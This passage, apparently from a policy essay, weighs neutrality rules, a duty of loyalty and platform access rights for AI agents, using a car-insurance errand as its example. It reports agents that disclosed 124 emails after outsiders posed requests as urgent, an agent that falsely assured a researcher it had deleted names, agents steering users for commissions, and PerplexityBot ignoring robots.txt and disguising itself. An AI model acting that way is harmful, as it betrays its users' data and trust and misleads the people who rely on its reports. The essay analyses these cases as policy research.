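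Ramzanali and Rajan provide sample text for a federal statute. They considered other routes, such as a regulation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer law, or voluntary commitments by the companies. They prefer a statute because an FTC regulation would surely end up in court, and companies have little reason to bind themselves.

The main clause uses the language of section 202 of the Communications Act. It would prohibit "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" among similarly situated customers, both in price and in the technical features that make a model usable, such as speed, reliability, request limits and access to new versions. The provider's own products and the companies it has invested in would count as customers. The provider could still charge more for better service, as long as it offered that service on fair terms.

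A provider also could not charge customers for switching to another model, or use private business information from a customer's application to compete with that customer. It would have to publish its prices, its reasons for refusing service and its rules on who gets priority.

Some of the drafting is too broad. The law would apply to anyone who offers a "foundation model", whatever the company's size, and its definition of that term might cover an online spam filter. Another clause would prohibit selling access to a model in a bundle with a product the model doesn't need. Read literally, that might stop OpenAI from including Dots in a ChatGPT subscription.

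Scarce capacity is a more serious difficulty. When computing power runs short, a model provider must decide whose requests wait. The draft would let it ration, but not to favour its affiliates. Ramzanali and Rajan give some evidence that such favouritism occurs. An FTC investigation found that a large cloud company had given a start-up lower priority for scarce chips in order to serve a partner that develops models. Regulators can also reject a weak claim of technical necessity. The European Commission did so when Meta excluded other companies' AI assistants from WhatsApp, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

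However, the rule would require a company that bought extra chips for its own agent to share them with competitors during a shortage, so the company might buy fewer. The rule also would not have guaranteed Windsurf all the capacity it wanted. Anthropic could have rationed every customer on the same basis, but it could not easily have singled out Windsurf over who was about to own it.

The draft also makes exceptions for security. A provider need not serve companies that are controlled by a foreign adversary or on government sanctions lists, and it may obey court orders and other laws. A further exception, for fraud and security incidents, mistakenly says that nothing in the law requires a provider to protect against them, when it should say that nothing prevents a provider from doing so. Congress could fix this easily, but under the current wording, a provider that blocked a suspected fraudster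 would have to rely on the general argument that its discrimination was reasonable.

### Rules only for gatekeepers

Besanson and Celani (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, propose duties that would bind fewer companies. "Inference" means running a trained model to answer requests. They think a model provider is unlikely to weaken a competitor by openly refusing to serve it. They cite research predicting that a dominant company may do better to keep weakened rivals in business, which preserves the range of products around its own while reducing the competition it faces. A provider could weaken rivals through small, lasting disadvantages such as slower answers, more errors or later access to new features. The official price could stay the same for everyone, so a rule about charges, like the one in the *Call* newspaper case, would not address the problem.

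They propose three obligations:

- **Equal quality.** The provider may not give its own products materially better service than it gives similar customers, after allowing for real differences in cost and risk.
- **Routing transparency.** When a model chooses among tools or services, the provider keeps records that an auditor can check. They show what the model could have chosen, what it chose, and whether a commercial relationship influenced the choice.
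- **Fair access.** Similar buyers get similar terms, with a fast procedure for settling disputes.

These duties would apply only if evidence shows that a provider is a gatekeeper. Besanson and Celani look for three signs: many products depend on the provider and would be expensive to switch to another, its service stays well ahead of close substitutes, and it has expanded into major products that compete with those of its customers.

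Anthropic, OpenAI and Google clearly show the last sign. The other signs are harder to establish and could change with each new generation of models. This approach would spare small companies that the Vanderbilt draft would cover. But a regulator would first have to prove which companies are gatekeepers, and the market might have a new leader by then.

Besanson and Celani also try to separate favouritism from good engineering. A model provider's own agent may respond faster because it runs in the same data centre as the model. They would compare customers in the same region who pay for the same level of service, and investigate only gaps that persist and have no technical explanation.

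Neutrality rules work for speed, but less well for skill. Suppose a company trains its model to use its own agent's tools. An independent agent provider could rent the same model at the same speed and price and still get worse results, even though the company hadn't discriminated against it in the way these rules prohibit. A rule strict enough to prevent this might also stop companies from improving their products by designing the model and the agent together.

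### A right to use what one has paid for

The blogger vrypan argues that AI companies should be able to charge whatever the market will bear, but that a customer who has paid for a model's output should be free to use it for any lawful purpose. That would include distillation, which means training a new model on the output of an existing one. An agent provider could then build a cheaper model of its own and stop depending on its supplier.

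The argument relies on an analogy with telephone companies, which could charge for calls but could not decide which lawful services their customers built on the network. vrypan accepts that the change would probably raise prices at first, since model providers could no longer afford to sell below cost to future competitors.

The analogy is only partly convincing. The FCC made telephone companies sell transmission to competing computer businesses, but those businesses used the network without copying it. Distillation reproduces some of the abilities the supplier paid to develop. Neutrality also does not require a right to distil, because a provider that prohibits distillation for every customer is treating them all alike. The provider would break a neutrality rule only if it enforced the prohibition against competitors and ignored it for partners.

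vrypan has another argument, that companies trained their models on humanity's accumulated knowledge and so owe the public the freedom to build on them. That may be fair, but it is a claim about what AI companies owe in return for their training data, and it would hold even if they treated every customer equally.

### Which assistant answers, and what it shows

Srinivasan, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, proposes "assistant neutrality" for the layer that users see. An assistant's provider can gain an advantage before the user has compared any options, because the phone's side button or wake word opens one assistant. It can gain another through the assistant's answers, which may leave out some sources or favour the provider's own services. In the Google search case, a US court restricted Google from making exclusive deals to have its search engine, browser and assistants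 installed as defaults, but it did not address how an assistant puts its answers together.

Srinivasan recommends four obligations. Phone makers could still choose a default assistant, but contracts could not reserve the phone's assistant button exclusively for it, and users could easily change the default. Assistants would have to disclose the sources they relied on. Competing assistants could buy access to search indexes and important datasets on fair terms. Independent overseers would publish figures, such as how often answers name their sources.

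The legal basis would be section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair methods of competition. In 2013 the FTC declined to impose a general neutrality duty on Google's search results, but in 2022 it adopted a broader reading of section 5.

The proposal deliberately does not regulate ranking, so no regulator would have to decide which answer is best. But this means an agent could link to all five insurers in the car insurance example, choose the one that paid a commission, and still comply.

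### Europe's ban on self-preferencing

European Union law goes further for the largest platforms. The *Digital Markets Act* (2022) applies to "gatekeepers", companies that the European Commission has designated because businesses depend on their services to reach customers. Article 6(5) prohibits gatekeepers from ranking their own services above similar services from other companies (self-preferencing) and requires their ranking conditions to be transparent, fair and non-discriminatory.

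On July 23, 2026, the European Commission found that Google Search had broken this rule. The Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026) lists the services that Google favoured, including its own shopping comparisons, flight and hotel listings, maps, translations and games. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*, reports a fine of €460 million and explains the Commission's test. Google breaks the rule if it offers a service distinct from search, other companies offer similar services in the search results, and Google treats its own better. A panel that lets users compare offers and start a purchase counts as a distinct service. The finding did not cover AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that Google shows above its links.

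The Act's wording suits AI agents well. It lists virtual assistants among the services it can regulate, and defines them as software that handles requests and gives access to other services. Its definition of "ranking" includes the prominence an assistant gives to goods or services, even if it presents only one result, so an agent that presents a single insurance policy has ranked the insurers.

But the ban applies only to services that the European Commission has designated. The Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925*, published in April 2026, lists 23, none of them a virtual assistant. In an accompanying document, the Commission says that no company had notified it of an assistant large enough to meet the thresholds. These include 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, and the law normally presumes a company's position to be entrenched only after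 it has reached both for three years running. Dots and Muse launched only in September 2026.

The Commission can designate a smaller service after an investigation, and has said it will consider whether some AI services count as virtual assistants. It does not appear to have designated any since. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, stresses in a white paper that a company's AI products alone can make it a gatekeeper only if they fit one of the Act's existing categories.

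The European Commission's *DMA Review* treats AI inside a designated service as already covered. An agent that Google built into its search engine could therefore face the ban years before an independent agent with the same powers.

Two other European decisions from 2026 affect AI assistants but don't require them to treat sellers equally. In July the Commission ordered Google to give competing assistants the same access to Android's features as its own Gemini by June 2027, according to Gizchina's *The EU Just Ordered Google to Open Android to Every AI Assistant* (2026). In August it designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under a separate law, the Digital Services Act. ChatGPT's search function must now undergo risk assessments and independent audits, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026). They put its search users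 in the EU at 159.1 million, so a popular agent could eventually pass the user threshold in the Digital Markets Act.

Even then, the ban might not cover the $60 commission. The insurer that pays it is a separate company, so choosing that insurer is not self-preferencing in the ordinary sense. The requirement of fair and non-discriminatory ranking might apply, but the Google case was about Google's own services, so it did not have to settle that question.

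### Do agent providers resemble public utilities?

Some commentators want to treat AI as a public utility, which could justify duties that go beyond equal treatment. In *AI as a Public Utility*, Sitaraman (2026) sets out what utilities have historically had in common. His examples include railways, telephones, banks, grain elevators and property insurers. Sitaraman, who directs the Vanderbilt group that published *AI Neutrality*, emphasises that lawmakers never used a strict test but asked whether a business resembled those they already regulated.

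Utilities tend to be inputs to many other activities and are often essential. Agents are also inputs to many activities, since people use them to shop, travel and handle correspondence, but they are not yet essential. In the survey of American adults described earlier, only 8% were using one.

Utilities also tend to sell services, which, unlike goods, customers cannot trade among themselves, and this gives the provider power over its customers. A subscription to an agent that runs on the provider's computers fits this pattern well, though an agent that runs entirely on the user's own device is closer to a good.

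Finally, something usually limits competition among utilities. Sitaraman lists several possibilities, and they apply unevenly to agents:

| Limit on competition | How well it fits agent providers |
|---|---|
| One or a few firms can serve everyone most efficiently | Better for model providers, which have very high fixed costs. An agent provider can rent a model. |
| The service becomes more valuable as more people use it | Weak among users. Stronger if shops connect only to the most popular agents. |
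| Firms must connect with one another, as postal services do | Limited so far, but it would matter more if agents routinely dealt with other companies' agents. |
| A firm has an effective monopoly over some users or at the point of sale, or switching is expensive | Strong for sellers, and growing for users who have given an agent their mail, passwords and preferences. |

The last of these is the best argument for regulation. A user may have several agents to choose from, but if they buy insurance only through Muse, an insurer can reach them only through Muse, even if it also deals with other agent providers. Sellers might therefore need protection even when users have plenty of choice. Utility law can accommodate this, because many of its rules protected businesses from other businesses.

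### Treating five insurers alike

Suppose a start-up provides the agent in the car insurance example and rents its model from a company with a competing agent. The Vanderbilt rule would stop the model provider from slowing the start-up's requests or withholding its newest model. The rule would not affect the $60 commission, because the start-up takes the money and the insurers are not the model provider's customers. The routing records that Besanson and Celani propose would reveal the commission, but a start-up would probably be too small for the duty to apply.

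A legislature could instead order the agent to treat the insurers alike, but it would have to define equal treatment. A telegraph company could send every merchant's message, whereas the agent can buy only one policy and has to reject four insurers. Choosing at random would be impartial but wouldn't help the user. The only sensible interpretation is that the agent must judge every insurer by the same criteria, and that the criteria must be the user's. The policies offer the same cover, so a user who cares about price should get the one for $1,150.

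But this user said only "Sort it out." The agent has to fill in the missing criteria, and its provider can influence how. The agent might give extra weight to quick online sign-up or a well-known brand because the insurer that pays commission does well on both. It would then favour that insurer even though it applied the same criteria to all five. A ban on commissions that differ between sellers would remove this incentive, but not the incentive to promote an insurer that the provider owns or has invested in.

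Personal preferences make unequal treatment harder to detect. Trade associations told the European Commission that online marketplaces should rank products by objective, reproducible criteria, and that personalisation should not excuse discrimination. That is reasonable for a shop such as Amazon, but an agent exists to follow one person's wishes. One driver may want the lowest price, while another will pay $60 more for an insurer that answers the telephone, so two people with identical cars could rightly get different policies. An insurer that loses a sale therefore cannot tell from the result alone whether the user's preferences or a sales commission decided it. The insurer's right to equal treatment depends on whether the agent was faithful to the user.

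## The case for a duty of loyalty to the user

People who hire an insurance broker expect help finding the policy that suits them, not equal treatment of every insurer. Supporters of a duty of loyalty think an AI agent resembles a broker more than a telegraph wire, because the user sets a goal and leaves the agent to choose how to reach it. They want the law to require agents to favour their users.

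Sally Hubbard makes this case in the Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* (June 2026). She argues that most people assume an agent works for them, but the company that controls it may profit from surveillance or from taking a cut of each sale. A traveller who asks for a plane ticket cannot tell whether the agent found the best price or charged extra and kept the difference. The agent may also have better information than the airline about how much the traveller would pay. Hubbard wants AI agents that do the work of human agents to carry the same fiduciary duties. Failing that, she thinks users should know when an agent is working for a corporation.

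### What a human agent owes

These duties come from agency law, the rules for people who act on behalf of someone else, known as the principal. Each American state has its own version, but courts treat the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary that the American Law Institute published in 2006, as an authoritative guide.

The central duty is loyalty. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) lists four things it forbids: profiting from deals made for the principal, helping the other side, competing with the principal, and using the principal's property or confidential information for anyone else's purposes. In the car insurance example, a loyal agent would have to buy the $1,150 policy, and its provider could not secretly keep a $60 commission, even if the cheapest insurer paid it. In that case the user would have lost nothing, but the provider would still have made a secret profit from the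 user's business, and a court could make it give up the money.

The duty of care requires the competence and diligence that agents normally show in similar circumstances, and more from those with special skills. An agent that overlooked a three-day gap between the old policy and the new one could breach this duty even if it had no conflict of interest.

Obedience means following lawful instructions and staying within the authority the principal has given. Instructions are often vague, and agency law allows for that. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) imagine an assistant whose boss says only that an urgent document must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant pays FedEx $150, although the postal service would have charged $75. The assistant probably had authority to use FedEx, because a reasonable person could have understood the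 instruction to allow it.

By the same test, "Sort it out" probably lets the agent replace the car policy but not add life insurance. The agent must also fill in whatever the user left unsaid, such as how much a well-known brand matters. The legal scholar Deborah DeMott, whom Kolt cites, explains that an agent may not exploit such gaps to benefit itself or a third party without the principal's consent. This rule gives a court a way to judge the agent's choice of insurer, which a rule of equal treatment does not.

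The duty of disclosure requires an agent to make a reasonable effort to tell the principal whatever the principal would want to know. Here that would include the commission, the cheaper policy and any failure to send the cancellation letter. The duty of confidentiality would stop the provider from using the user's accident history to sell advertising, or from telling insurers the most the user would pay.

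But these duties protect the principal, and the sister who wrote about the accident is only a correspondent, so loyalty gives her no protection of her own. If her email would help the user, a loyal agent should use it.

### Why telling the user is not enough

*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, argues that it would not be enough for a provider to tell users about its commissions. Disclosure works only if people have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and an alternative if they dislike the terms. A user may never see the options an agent rejected, and may have let the agent accept a website's terms without asking.

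Stocker and Lehr (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*. They use the term "shadow principals" for advertisers, model providers and others whose aims may influence an agent that supposedly serves its user. Identifying these shadow principals is only part of the solution, because most users can do little to change a commercial model beyond rewording their requests.

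Genasci Smith and colleagues would therefore impose a duty of loyalty on both the agent provider and the company that trained the model. Those companies would have to:

- tell users about referral fees, revenue sharing and other commercial ties that could influence the agent;
- prevent the agent from steering users towards the companies' own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests;
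- use what the agent learns only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to another use;
- get the user's explicit approval before certain high-stakes actions, for example in financial services.

The ban on steering leaves open how much harm is "material". A user who pays $1,210 instead of $1,150 loses about 5%. A court might think that trivial, even though the provider would collect $60 from every customer it steered. The rule on data has a different weakness. If people don't have time to evaluate a disclosure, they probably won't evaluate a request for consent either.

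The duty would apply only while an agent is acting with a user's authority, and only to the task it is performing. It is modeled on the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, which makes a company a fiduciary only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions. The duty would apply first in healthcare and finance, because fiduciary duties already exist there. Car insurance might well be included, but shopping would mostly come later.

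Genasci Smith and colleagues think a duty of loyalty to the user would need new legislation or regulation, because courts are unlikely to find such a duty in existing law. The law treats software as an instrument of the person using it, and a legal agency relationship requires the principal to have direct control over what the agent does. The draft AI AGENT Act would put some duties of this kind into a federal statute.

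They also doubt that private lawsuits alone would enforce the duty. A user who never learns about the cheaper policy will not sue, and few people would hire a lawyer to recover $60. They would therefore require companies to report serious incidents, including unauthorised actions and financial losses, to the Federal Trade Commission.

### Fitting the law to software

Kolt finds agency law useful for identifying what can go wrong with AI agents, but doubts that its usual remedies will work on software. The duty of disclosure covers what an agent knows or should know, and researchers have no settled way to tell what a model "knows" or whether it reports this knowledge accurately.

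*AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, describes an agent that assured a researcher it had deleted certain names. The agent had removed the names from a memory file, but they were still in the text of the current session. A human assistant who gave the same assurance would have been lying or careless, but the software had no reliable way to tell the two kinds of storage apart.

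Another difficulty is that agency law controls human agents partly through money, by letting them share in profits or making them pay for disloyalty. A model has no wealth to protect, and training it to seek wealth would create the conflict of interest that the law is meant to prevent. Kolt adds that AI agents often do harm because they are incompetent at an unfamiliar task, whereas the classic problem with human agents is motivation.

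These are good reasons not to impose duties on the software, but weaker reasons not to impose them on the company, which responds to penalties and knows whether an insurer is paying it. Kolt also considers a presumption of disloyalty, under which an agent would have to explain how its actions served the user. If the company bore that burden instead, the user would not need to prove why the agent chose the more expensive policy.

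Desai and Riedl use agency law to specify goals and harms that engineers can design for. They warn against treating software as a legal agent, because companies could then blame it for their own failures. Air Canada tried this after its chatbot wrongly promised a customer a discount, suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument.

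Their main example is a user who asks for a phonograph costing less than $450. The agent buys one for $350 when another seller has the same one for $300. The agent was helpful, because it met every requirement, but it was not loyal. It might have chosen the more expensive seller to earn a commission, or because that seller campaigns against animal cruelty, a cause the model learned to favour in training. A ban on commissions would not prevent the second kind of disloyalty.

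AI companies commonly train models to be helpful, harmless and honest. Desai and Riedl would add loyalty, and disclosure of whether an agent is acting on a user's behalf. They point to a conflict in OpenAI's February 2025 specification for its models, which ranked platform and developer instructions above the user's. In one approved example, a shop's AI assistant declines to sell a competitor's product and offers to describe the shop's own.

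Such an assistant would legally represent the shop, which is reasonable if customers know whose assistant it is. A personal agent that likewise put its provider's instructions ahead of its user's wishes would be more troubling, because the provider could secretly instruct it to prefer one insurer. Better training could prevent this, but only if the provider chose to give up the resulting income.

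### One agent, several masters

Cheong and colleagues also want users protected, but think current AI agents cannot meet the duties of human agents. A human agent usually has one principal and does their own reasoning. An AI agent's behaviour depends on the company that trained the model, the company that runs it, the developer that built the product, and the user. If the agent chooses the wrong insurance policy, the cause might be the training, a hidden instruction or a faulty tool, and the user cannot see any of these.

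Outsiders can also influence the agent, because it reads their messages and its user's instructions as text in the same stream. Cheong and colleagues report a case in which agents disclosed 124 emails containing bank details, medical records and Social Security numbers after someone other than the owner described a request as urgent. The disclosure betrayed the agents' owners even though the agents gained nothing from it.

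*Agents Aren't Agents*, a related conference submission, raises the stronger objection that an agent could not give the user undivided loyalty without overriding its provider's safety rules. An agent without those rules would be what some scholars call an "AI henchman", which carries out orders even when they are illegal or harmful.

Agency law weakens this objection because it requires obedience only to lawful instructions. A broker who refuses to lie to an insurer about who was driving has not been disloyal. A provider could keep its rules against fraud and still owe the user loyalty when choosing an insurance policy. Distinguishing safety rules from commercial ones is harder. A provider might exclude an insurer as a fraud risk when the real reason is that the insurer pays no commission, and an outsider could not tell the difference.

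Contracts could also weaken the duty. According to *Agents Aren't Agents*, courts generally let the parties modify fiduciary duties if the principal consents, and people routinely accept terms from large digital services that they can't negotiate. Those terms can cap damages, rule out class actions and require private arbitration. A provider could also make users approve each result and then treat a bad outcome as the user's own decision.

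Legislatures have dealt with this problem in other professions by creating duties that a contract cannot remove. California, for example, requires talent agents to have a licence and prohibits them from sharing fees with the employers who hire their clients. No comparable statute covers most of what AI agents do, such as managing email. A duty of loyalty would probably achieve little if providers could disclaim it in their terms of service.

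Cheong and colleagues suggest dividing responsibility among the companies involved, as the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 does among financial firms. They also suggest making it easier to prove a case when the defendant holds the evidence, which would ease the kind of trouble the *Call* newspaper had proving its case against Western Union.

### Information fiduciaries and agent advocates

The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed a similar duty in 2015 for digital companies that hold large amounts of personal data. He argued that they should be "information fiduciaries", with duties like those of financial advisers who handle clients' money. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog developed the idea into a duty of loyalty, which they thought dealt with the companies' power over users better than asking people to read and accept privacy notices.

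The proposals led to some discussion among legislators but remained largely academic. Cheong and colleagues, citing a 2019 critique by Lina Khan and David Pozen, say this is partly because agency law fits platforms poorly. A social network serves many users with conflicting interests, influences what all of them see, and rarely accepts a particular task from any one of them. An AI agent does accept such tasks, so it is much more like a broker.

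A duty of loyalty to the user can also conflict with directors' duties to shareholders, who may want the commission. Genasci Smith and colleagues reply that healthcare and financial companies already manage both kinds of duty, and that the duty to the patient or client sometimes comes first.

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, propose changing who controls the agent. They expect most early agents to be "platform agents", which serve the large platform companies or the AI companies that hope to replace them. They propose instead "agent advocates", which act only for their users and could run on a user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud. To make this practical, they recommend public access to computing power and independent models, shared technical standards, and rules that stop platforms from shutting out competitors.

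They accept that nobody knows how to make an agent reliably loyal. A company that sells agent advocates might also change its strategy later, and many people may prefer the convenience of a large company's product. Running an agent locally would keep the user's mail away from the provider and make hidden instructions easier to find, but it would not remove preferences that the model learned in training, so the user might still end up with the $350 phonograph.

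### Partial to the user or fair to everyone

Kapoor and colleagues distinguish representatives, who act for one party, from go-betweens, who deal with both. They also distinguish intermediaries that pass along whatever they receive from those that shape the relationship. A telegraph company was a go-between that passed messages along. A loyal AI agent would be a representative, and its choices would largely determine which insurer the user dealt with at all. The two duties therefore give different answers in the insurance example:

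| Situation | Duty of neutrality | Duty of loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| Who has a right to fair conduct? | The insurers, if the duty covers sellers, and users as a group | The user who gave the instruction |
| One insurer pays the provider $60 | Forbidden if it affects the choice | Forbidden unless the user knows and agrees |
| All five insurers pay the same $60 | Allowed | Forbidden unless the user knows and agrees |
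| The agent could bargain for a lower price | It may not favour the user over the insurers | It should bargain, within the law |
| The sister's email would help the user | Keep it secret and make no other use of it | Use it for the user, even against her |

Equal commissions satisfy neutrality, but the user might still object because insurers may recover the cost through higher prices. Conversely, a user might accept a free agent that recommends only insurers who pay, and loyalty would allow this if the user really understood the arrangement. Insurers that did not pay would still lose the sale, and they would have no claim because the agent's duty is owed only to the user.

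Loyalty has limits that protect other people. An agent may hide the highest price its user would pay, but it may not lie to an insurer about the user's accidents, because human agents are personally liable for fraud even when they act on instructions. Desai and Riedl stress that agency law also protects the people an agent deals with. A principal cannot keep the good contracts an agent was authorised to make and disown the bad ones, and an agent who hides the principal's existence or identity is also bound by the contract. This gives human agents a reason to say whom they represent. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that AI agents often log in with the user's own password, so an insurer may not know it is dealing with an AI agent.

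Loyalty also would not make bargaining fair, because two perfectly loyal agents could still reach a one-sided deal if one negotiated much better than the other. Stocker and Lehr expect that people and companies with more money and skill may have better agents, which could lead to an arms race.

Conflicts can also arise between two users of the same provider. Suppose one wants to sell a used car and the other wants to buy it, and both rely on Muse. A human broker could not act for both without their consent. Meta could give each user a separate agent that takes that user's side, but each agent would have to keep its user's limits secret from the other agent. Meta itself would have to stay neutral between the two users, so it could not quietly give one of them a better model.

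## The case for making platforms admit users' agents

A loyal agent is of little use if platforms refuse to deal with it. If the cheapest of the five insurers blocks AI agents from its website, even a loyal agent will have to buy a more expensive policy. Some scholars and one US senator therefore want to put a duty like a carrier's on platforms. They argue that an agent chosen by a user should be able to do anything on a platform that the user may do.

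Such a duty is a form of interoperability, which means one company's product can work with another's. American telephone law has precedents for it. *Carterfone* let customers attach their own devices to the network. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) cites a later precedent, Congress's 1996 requirement that telephone companies let customers keep their numbers when they moved to a competitor. The FCC then extended the rule to mobile phones, which increased competition among mobile companies.

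### A right the user already has

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) defends the duty from first principles. Its delegation principle is that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an authenticated agent, and a platform would need a strong reason to block that agent. The agent needs no right of its own because it only exercises the user's.

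The argument depends on whether a user's right to use a platform includes using it through an agent. Someone who has paid for a parcel can send a friend to collect it, but a gym member can't send a friend to exercise in their place. A platform whose terms prohibit automated access is offering something more like the gym membership.

Pattison and colleagues think those terms are out of date. Platforms wrote them with scrapers in mind, programs that copy web pages in bulk, often for the profit of the company running them. Unlike a scraper, an agent can keep to what its user could have done by hand.

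Their account also helps explain why platforms are suspicious of agents. Website owners used to list their wishes about automated visitors in a file called robots.txt, and most scrapers respected them. Some early AI agents, such as PerplexityBot, ignored the file and disguised themselves. Newer agents can control a browser in which the user has already logged in, which makes them hard to distinguish from the user.

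Two further principles are meant to end this contest. Transparency would require platforms to disclose how they treat agents, and agents to identify their purpose and the person they act for. Proportional restriction would let platforms limit agents only to prevent concrete harms, and only by the least restrictive means. Heavy traffic is one plausible harm. In 2000 a court stopped an auction aggregator whose program produced about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic. A platform with that problem would have to try limiting the number of requests before banning agents altogether.

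In *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights*, Boulos (2025) explains why existing law would not produce this result. Antitrust law corrects abuses of monopoly power, but blocking agents is common across the industry. Rules against discrimination don't help either, because a platform that blocks every agent treats them all alike. Boulos therefore wants a specific right of access to the data and systems that people depend on. He is head of policy at Imbue, a company that builds tools for AI agents and would benefit from such a right.

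A carrier's duty to serve is separate from its duty not to discriminate. Western Union could have charged every newspaper the same price and still broken the law by refusing to carry their messages. Users whose agents are blocked by a website need the site to have a duty to serve, which a neutrality rule alone would not impose.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The main American case concerns Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet's optional agent, the Assistant, can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under two anti-hacking laws, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued.

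Amazon had a strong precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against a company that logged in to Facebook with its users' permission. Under that ruling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), a platform can revoke another company's access even if users shared their passwords, and continuing after a written demand to stop is unauthorised access.

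On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit nevertheless cancelled the order against Perplexity. Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the decision depended on how Comet works. When a user asks for an item, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page in the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back navigation instructions. The browser, which runs on the user's computer, requests the pages from Amazon.

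The hacking law applies to whoever "accesses" a computer. The judges held that only a person can do this, that the Assistant is a tool, and that the user is therefore the one who accesses Amazon's computers. The California claim failed for the same reason. The court added that the order "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

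The ruling is a narrow victory for delegation. The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on these two claims, and returned the case to the district court. Amazon can still restrict agents in its terms of service, and the ruling does not require it to admit them. The reasoning may also not protect an agent that opens Amazon's pages from its provider's servers, because the provider's computers would then be contacting Amazon's directly.

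On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case (FindLaw, 2026), but the court left the ruling in place on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint. It now accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The accusation could be serious because the ruling relied on an account of what those servers do. Amazon also blocked Meta's Muse from its store, which shows that the ruling does little to limit platforms that prefer technical barriers to lawsuits.

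### WhatsApp's ban on rival chatbots

Meta has been on the other side of a similar dispute, over its exclusion of other companies' general-purpose chatbots from WhatsApp, where it offers its own assistant. The European Commission's interim order against the exclusion applies only while an investigation continues, so it doesn't settle whether Meta broke competition law.

The delegation principle fits this dispute less well. A WhatsApp user writes to such a chatbot much as they would to a friend or a shop. The chatbot does not operate the user's account, so the dispute is mainly about whether an AI company may reach customers through WhatsApp. Competition law can address this because Meta has a rival product to protect. Competition law would be harder to use against a bank that blocked every agent and had none of its own.

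### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed a law that would create a right of access and impose duties on the agents that use it. His office published a discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* on June 29, and he introduced the bill as S. 5051 on July 21. The text probably changed little, though details such as deadlines and thresholds may differ. Both versions have 25 pages and cite the same federal laws, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, describes the same main provisions in the introduced bill.

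The bill grew out of Senator Mark Warner's ACCESS Act, first introduced in 2019. The 2025 version of that act applied to communications platforms with more than 100 million monthly users in the United States, according to Warner's office (2025). It would have let users delegate their account settings, content and online interactions to a trusted service.

The June draft lowers the threshold and covers more kinds of business. It applies to consumer services with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the previous year, including social media, shops, personal finance and AI services. ChatGPT might therefore have to admit other companies' agents. Many insurers would fall below the threshold, so in the insurance errand an agent could have a right to enter a large email service but not to get a quote from many insurers.

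Users of a covered platform could appoint one or more "custodial user agents", which the draft defines as software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with the platform in a transparent, documented, limited and revocable way. The agent could manage the user's purchases, posts, interactions and account settings "on the same terms as a user", with no greater access than the user has.

#### Fees, refusals and equal access

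Platforms would have to maintain an interface for agents on "fair, reasonable, and nondiscriminatory" terms. They could set limits on the number and type of requests and charge agent providers who went over them. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from Senator Mark Warner's office gives the example of an agent that checks a price thousands of times an hour. Fees and limits would have to be in proportion to the cost, complexity and risk of giving access, and a provider could ask the FTC to review them.

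A platform could turn away an agent whose provider had not registered with the FTC, one that repeatedly facilitated fraud or malicious activity, or one whose user had withdrawn consent. It could also refuse an agent that failed its security and privacy standards, but it would have to file those standards with the FTC for publication. Under the draft, such a refusal sets off a procedure:

1. The platform reports its reasons to the FTC and notifies the agent provider.
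2. The provider has 14 days to meet the standards. The number is in brackets in the draft, which usually means that the drafters had not settled it. The platform may keep the agent out during this time.
3. The provider can appeal to the FTC, which may order access if the refusal was arbitrary or if the platform's evidence did not support it.

The New York judge drew much the same line between identification and obstruction by allowing Western Union to demand a label but not a power of attorney. But the draft gives the FTC no deadline for deciding appeals, so a refusal could ruin a start-up even if the FTC overturned it a year later.

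Platforms that offer their own agents would also have to give competing agents equivalent access. For example, if Amazon's assistant Alexa can use a particular connection to Amazon's shop, Amazon would have to offer competing agents a "functionally equivalent" version. This provision is the closest to the old rule that Western Union had to carry a rival's telegrams. The draft also prohibits interface changes whose purpose or substantial effect is to unreasonably undermine agents' access.

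#### Registration and certification

Every agent provider would have to register with the FTC before its agent used these interfaces. The FTC could accept a provider's own statement that it complied, and the FTC or an approved certification body would then evaluate the registration within 180 days. The draft does not make clear whether the agent could start work in the meantime.

The draft counts people who run an agent only for themselves as providers, so a hobbyist with an agent on a home computer would also have to register. This burden is odd because users have the most control when they run their own agents.

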